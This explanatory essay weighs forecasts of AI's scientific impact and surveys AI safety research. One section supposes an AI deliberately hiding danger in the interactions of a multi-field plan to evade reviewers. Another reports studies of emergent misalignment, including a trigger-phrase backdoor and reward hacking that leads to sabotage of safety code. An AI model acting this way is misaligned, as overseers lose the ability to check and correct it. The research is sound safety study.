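| Laboratories work several times faster because AI does most of their tasks | Effect | No |
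| 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Effect | Partly |
| Far fewer people die of malaria | Effect | Hardly |

The forecast that AI will outperform people at most tasks could come true even if no system ever linked biology to logistics, because AI could do so with a long list of separate skills. Malaria deaths depend heavily on whether poor countries can deliver existing treatments. Amodei's forecast for biology depends most on finding connections, because he expects AI to make hundreds of discoveries by connecting what biologists already know. If few such connections exist, he has one less reason to expect major discoveries to come ten times as often, though AI could still speed up biology by doing most of the work.

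### Amodei and the expert panels

Amodei expects that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for making these predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a slower view. In June and July 2026, the institute asked its regular panel of AI experts what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. The table shows their median answers.

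| Outcome | In 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 0.5 million in 2050 |
| American life expectancy | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

Even with rapid progress, the panel expects lower life expectancy by 2100 than Amodei thinks possible within about a decade of powerful AI. Their views on infectious disease are closer than they seem. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would matter most, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Amodei also says that whether these diseases can be eradicated everywhere depends on poverty.

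Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for American economic growth around 2050 was 3.5% a year if the scenario happened, compared with 2.5% overall. The AI experts' median for the same scenario was 5.3%. No group's median came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

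These forecasters' rapid scenario assumes AI at least as capable as Amodei's. It includes robots that outperform people at most physical work, while Amodei's powerful AI has no body and has to direct existing equipment. The forecasters and Amodei disagree about whether very capable AI can get round slow experiments, construction and institutions within a few years. Amodei thinks a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year, and that researchers could develop many at once. The economists' reasons for expecting slower change, collected in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, include the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Those who forecast the highest growth tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs.

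Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variation in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 by source. Most of it came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about how far AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%.

An example shows why the second figure is so small. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts are almost the same, at 2.46% and 2.58%. If both instead expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, their forecasts would be 4.3% and 7.9%. Disagreement about capability therefore matters much more among people who expect enormous effects than among people who expect modest ones.

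Only about 3% of the experts invited to the survey completed it, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the effects of machines like these. GDP would also miss much of the value of a cure for cancer. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to be optimistic about its benefits. But the surveys at least show that people can expect very capable AI without accepting his timetable for biology.

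### Why cheap checking matters so much

Two variables explain much of the difference between fields: how cheap it is to check a result, and how much of the work can happen on a computer. The first has a simple effect on costs:

cost per success = (cost of proposing an idea + cost of checking it) / share of ideas that succeed

Suppose that in one field an idea costs $9 to propose and $1 to check. If AI made proposals free, each success would cost a tenth as much. In another field, an idea costs $1 to propose and $99 to check, so free proposals would save only 1%. Doubling the share of ideas that succeed would halve the cost of each success in both fields. Where checking is expensive, AI would therefore help more by finding a few well-chosen connections than by producing many cheap ideas, which are most useful where checking is cheap.

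The second variable determines how much of the process AI can carry out without waiting for people or equipment. Jones notes that work that a single mistake can ruin, such as designing a rocket, needs extra verification tasks. If AI could reliably check its own work, it could take over more of the research and leave people less to check.

| Field | Cost of checking | Work possible on a computer | Expected effect of advanced AI |
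|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Low if a computer can check the proof | Almost all | Very fast progress |
| Software | Low for tests, high for usefulness | Almost all | Much more code, smaller gains for users |
| Drug development | Very high | The early stages | More candidates soon, more medicines later |
| Energy systems | Low in simulation, high once built | Planning and control | Better operation soon, slow construction |

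### What would count against these expectations?

**Pure mathematics.** *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, by 2040. The experts answered before the mathematical results of 2026, so the figure is probably out of date. Expecting very fast progress would look wrong if most of OpenAI's October proofs failed when people checked them, or if other mathematicians found little use for the correct ones.

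AI can test whether a program runs correctly, but only users can show whether they want it. If total use of new software began to rise as quickly as the amount of code, the expected gap between the two would be closing. If AI agents reviewed and released code as well as writing it, and releases still barely rose, something other than the tasks people do after the code is written would be limiting releases.

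**Drug development.** According to OpenAI, clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, so a typical drug that entered trials in late 2026 would finish them in about 2034. A lack of new medicines by 2030 would therefore be weak evidence against Amodei's forecast. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported in July that American regulators had approved no drug discovered by AI, and that some sceptics expect the failure rate of new drugs to stay around 90%.

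Phase II success rates would provide earlier evidence. If at least 60 of the next 100 drug candidates with AI-proposed targets passed, instead of the usual 34 or so, that would be strong evidence against the slow view, unless companies had chosen easier diseases. If only about 34 passed, that would count against the hope that AI finds better theories of disease.

In energy systems, software can forecast demand and schedule power plants, and engineers can compare its decisions with past ones. AI will therefore probably improve how grids run, but construction will probably stay slow because new power lines still need materials, builders and permission. The forecast of better operation would be wrong if grids that adopted AI ran no more cheaply or reliably than similar grids that didn't. If the typical wait to connect a new American power plant fell from five years to two without any change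 in the rules, the forecast of slow construction would be wrong.

AI will also increase demand for electricity. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to use 4% of American electricity in 2030, or 7.4% with rapid progress, up from about 1% in 2024.

### Competence in dangerous fields

A system that knows vaccine design, computer security and logistics also knows much of what an attacker would want to know. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing as a new country. He worries that they might have hostile aims, help terrorists, or help a dictator or company seize power. He also worries that, even if peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world too fast for it to stay stable.

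On the first worry, he points out that such a population could divide its efforts among software, hacking, physical research, building relationships and statecraft. This would require competence in each field and some coordination, but no new links between the fields. Doubts about whether AI can make original connections therefore do little to reduce this worry.

General intelligence could also make misuse easier by supplying several kinds of expertise at once. Suppose a destructive project requires four kinds of expertise, and one in ten would-be attackers has each kind. If the four are independent, one attacker in 10,000 has them all. A narrow system that supplied one kind would raise that to one in 1,000, and a general system that supplied three would raise it to one in ten. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can recruit one another and would still need materials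 and unwritten laboratory skills. A collection of narrow systems open to everyone could supply the same expertise.

Narrow systems can also be dangerous on their own. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported setting their drug design program to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, it had listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and producing a poison is much harder than predicting one.

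Harmful uses of AI, like beneficial ones, should advance fastest where results come quickly and the work happens on computers. Hacking should therefore advance early, because it is done entirely on computers and a hacker can find out within seconds whether an attack works. Biological weapons, like medicines, require slow and uncertain laboratory work. But an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval or a product that works reliably, so some of the delays in drug development may not apply.

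### Plans that no specialist can assess

People often keep control of a powerful adviser by asking experts to check its advice, but this gets harder when a plan draws on several fields. A chemist could have approved the vaccine that turned cloudy, and a transport planner the rough roads, without either noticing the waste. A plan that draws on two fields has one pair that might interact, while a plan that draws on six has 15. Six reviewers who each know a different field could check every field without checking how any two interact.

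An honest AI system could make this kind of mistake. A system with harmful aims could deliberately choose a plan whose danger lay in the interactions between its parts, where reviewers were least likely to look. Reviewers could respond by meeting to discuss the plan, trying it on a small scale, or requiring the AI to list every assumption about one part that another part depends on. A second AI system with equally broad knowledge might also help, unless it had the same faults as the first. These checks all take time, which reduces the advantage of having the plan.

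### Can bad behaviour transfer too?

One well-known argument for expecting AI to develop harmful aims relies on transfer across fields. The argument is that a model trained to write programs, prove theorems and design drugs will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly everything, and will carry that habit into the real world. Amodei thinks this is too vague to be a proof, because real models pick up many humanlike tendencies and don't pursue one goal single-mindedly. He still considers it plausible that some models will develop persistent destructive behaviour, for reasons nobody predicted.

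In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case in which training a model on one task changed its behaviour on others. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. When they then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

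The 20% figure comes from questions chosen to show the effect, and the rate was about 6% on a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance. Still, their comparisons make the effect hard to dismiss. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, as did one trained on flawed code that users had requested for teaching a computer security class. The change therefore seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so an ordinary safety test could have missed the problem.

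Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect more reliably in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

A likely explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and that training on harmful answers makes a malicious character more likely to appear. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better.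 The flawed code therefore probably made GPT-4o more likely to express ideas about enslaving people that it had already learned. This resembles the theory that maths training changes how often a model uses strategies it already has.

The damage can be easy to repair, but developers may not notice it. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that the problem can arise without any deliberately harmful examples. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards on real tasks where cheating was possible. After the model learned to cheat, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of tests.

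Their most surprising fix was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75–90%, presumably because cheating no longer suggested a dishonest character. This is useful, though tasks that a model can't cheat on would be better.

These experiments give some support to the case for narrow systems. If developers train AlphaFold on bad data, it predicts bad protein shapes, but it has no opinions about people for the training to change. Giving a general model extra training is often the cheapest way to make a "medical" or "coding" system, but a system made this way loses that advantage because it keeps the general model's full range of possible behaviour.

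### Could society stop short of general agents?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that society can get most of what it wants from AI without building AGI. He thinks the most dangerous systems combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy (the ability to pursue goals with little supervision). AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties and block systems that have all three.

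He proposes enforcing this partly through limits on computing. No developer could use more than 10^27 operations to train a system, or run one at more than 10^20 operations a second. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would also face strict legal liability for harm. Computing is easier to measure than generality but only roughly tracks it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years developers could achieve within the same limit what once took 32 times as much computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

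In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a general system without agency or goals of its own to pursue in the world. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system could also check actions proposed by AI agents. If it put the chance of serious harm from an action at 3%, a rule that allowed at most 1% would block that action. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, but nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the best agents.

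Bengio's proposal fits the cross-field claim better than a ban on breadth would, because a system that only answers questions could still have the knowledge of both fields needed to find a link between them. The main loss would be the other work that agents could do, such as running analyses and laboratory robots. Suppose a system that only answers questions could do the work that accounts for 30% of a laboratory's spending, and an agent that also ran the analyses and robots could do 60%. If each did its share perfectly and at no cost, Jones's formula would make research about twice as fast with the first system and about six times as fast with the second. Some searches for links would suffer too. The Claude agents that examined 200,000 enzymes ran programs and followed up what they found, although scientists could perhaps have approved each stage.

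Gwern made a more basic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent can choose which data to collect and which calculation to do next, so it should learn faster and perform better than a tool that waits for instructions. Users also have an incentive to turn tools into agents. A short program could repeatedly ask a question-answering system for the best next step and carry out the answer. The restriction would therefore have to cover how people use a system as well as how developers build it.

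Competition makes any restriction harder to keep. A company that sold only tools could lose customers to one that sold agents, and a government might fear that a rival's agents would give it a military advantage. Aguirre replies that nobody wins a race to build something they can't control, and he wants the United States and China to agree on limits that they could enforce by tracking advanced chips. That reply won't persuade a government that thinks it can control its own agents, because it will see mainly the advantage of having them first.
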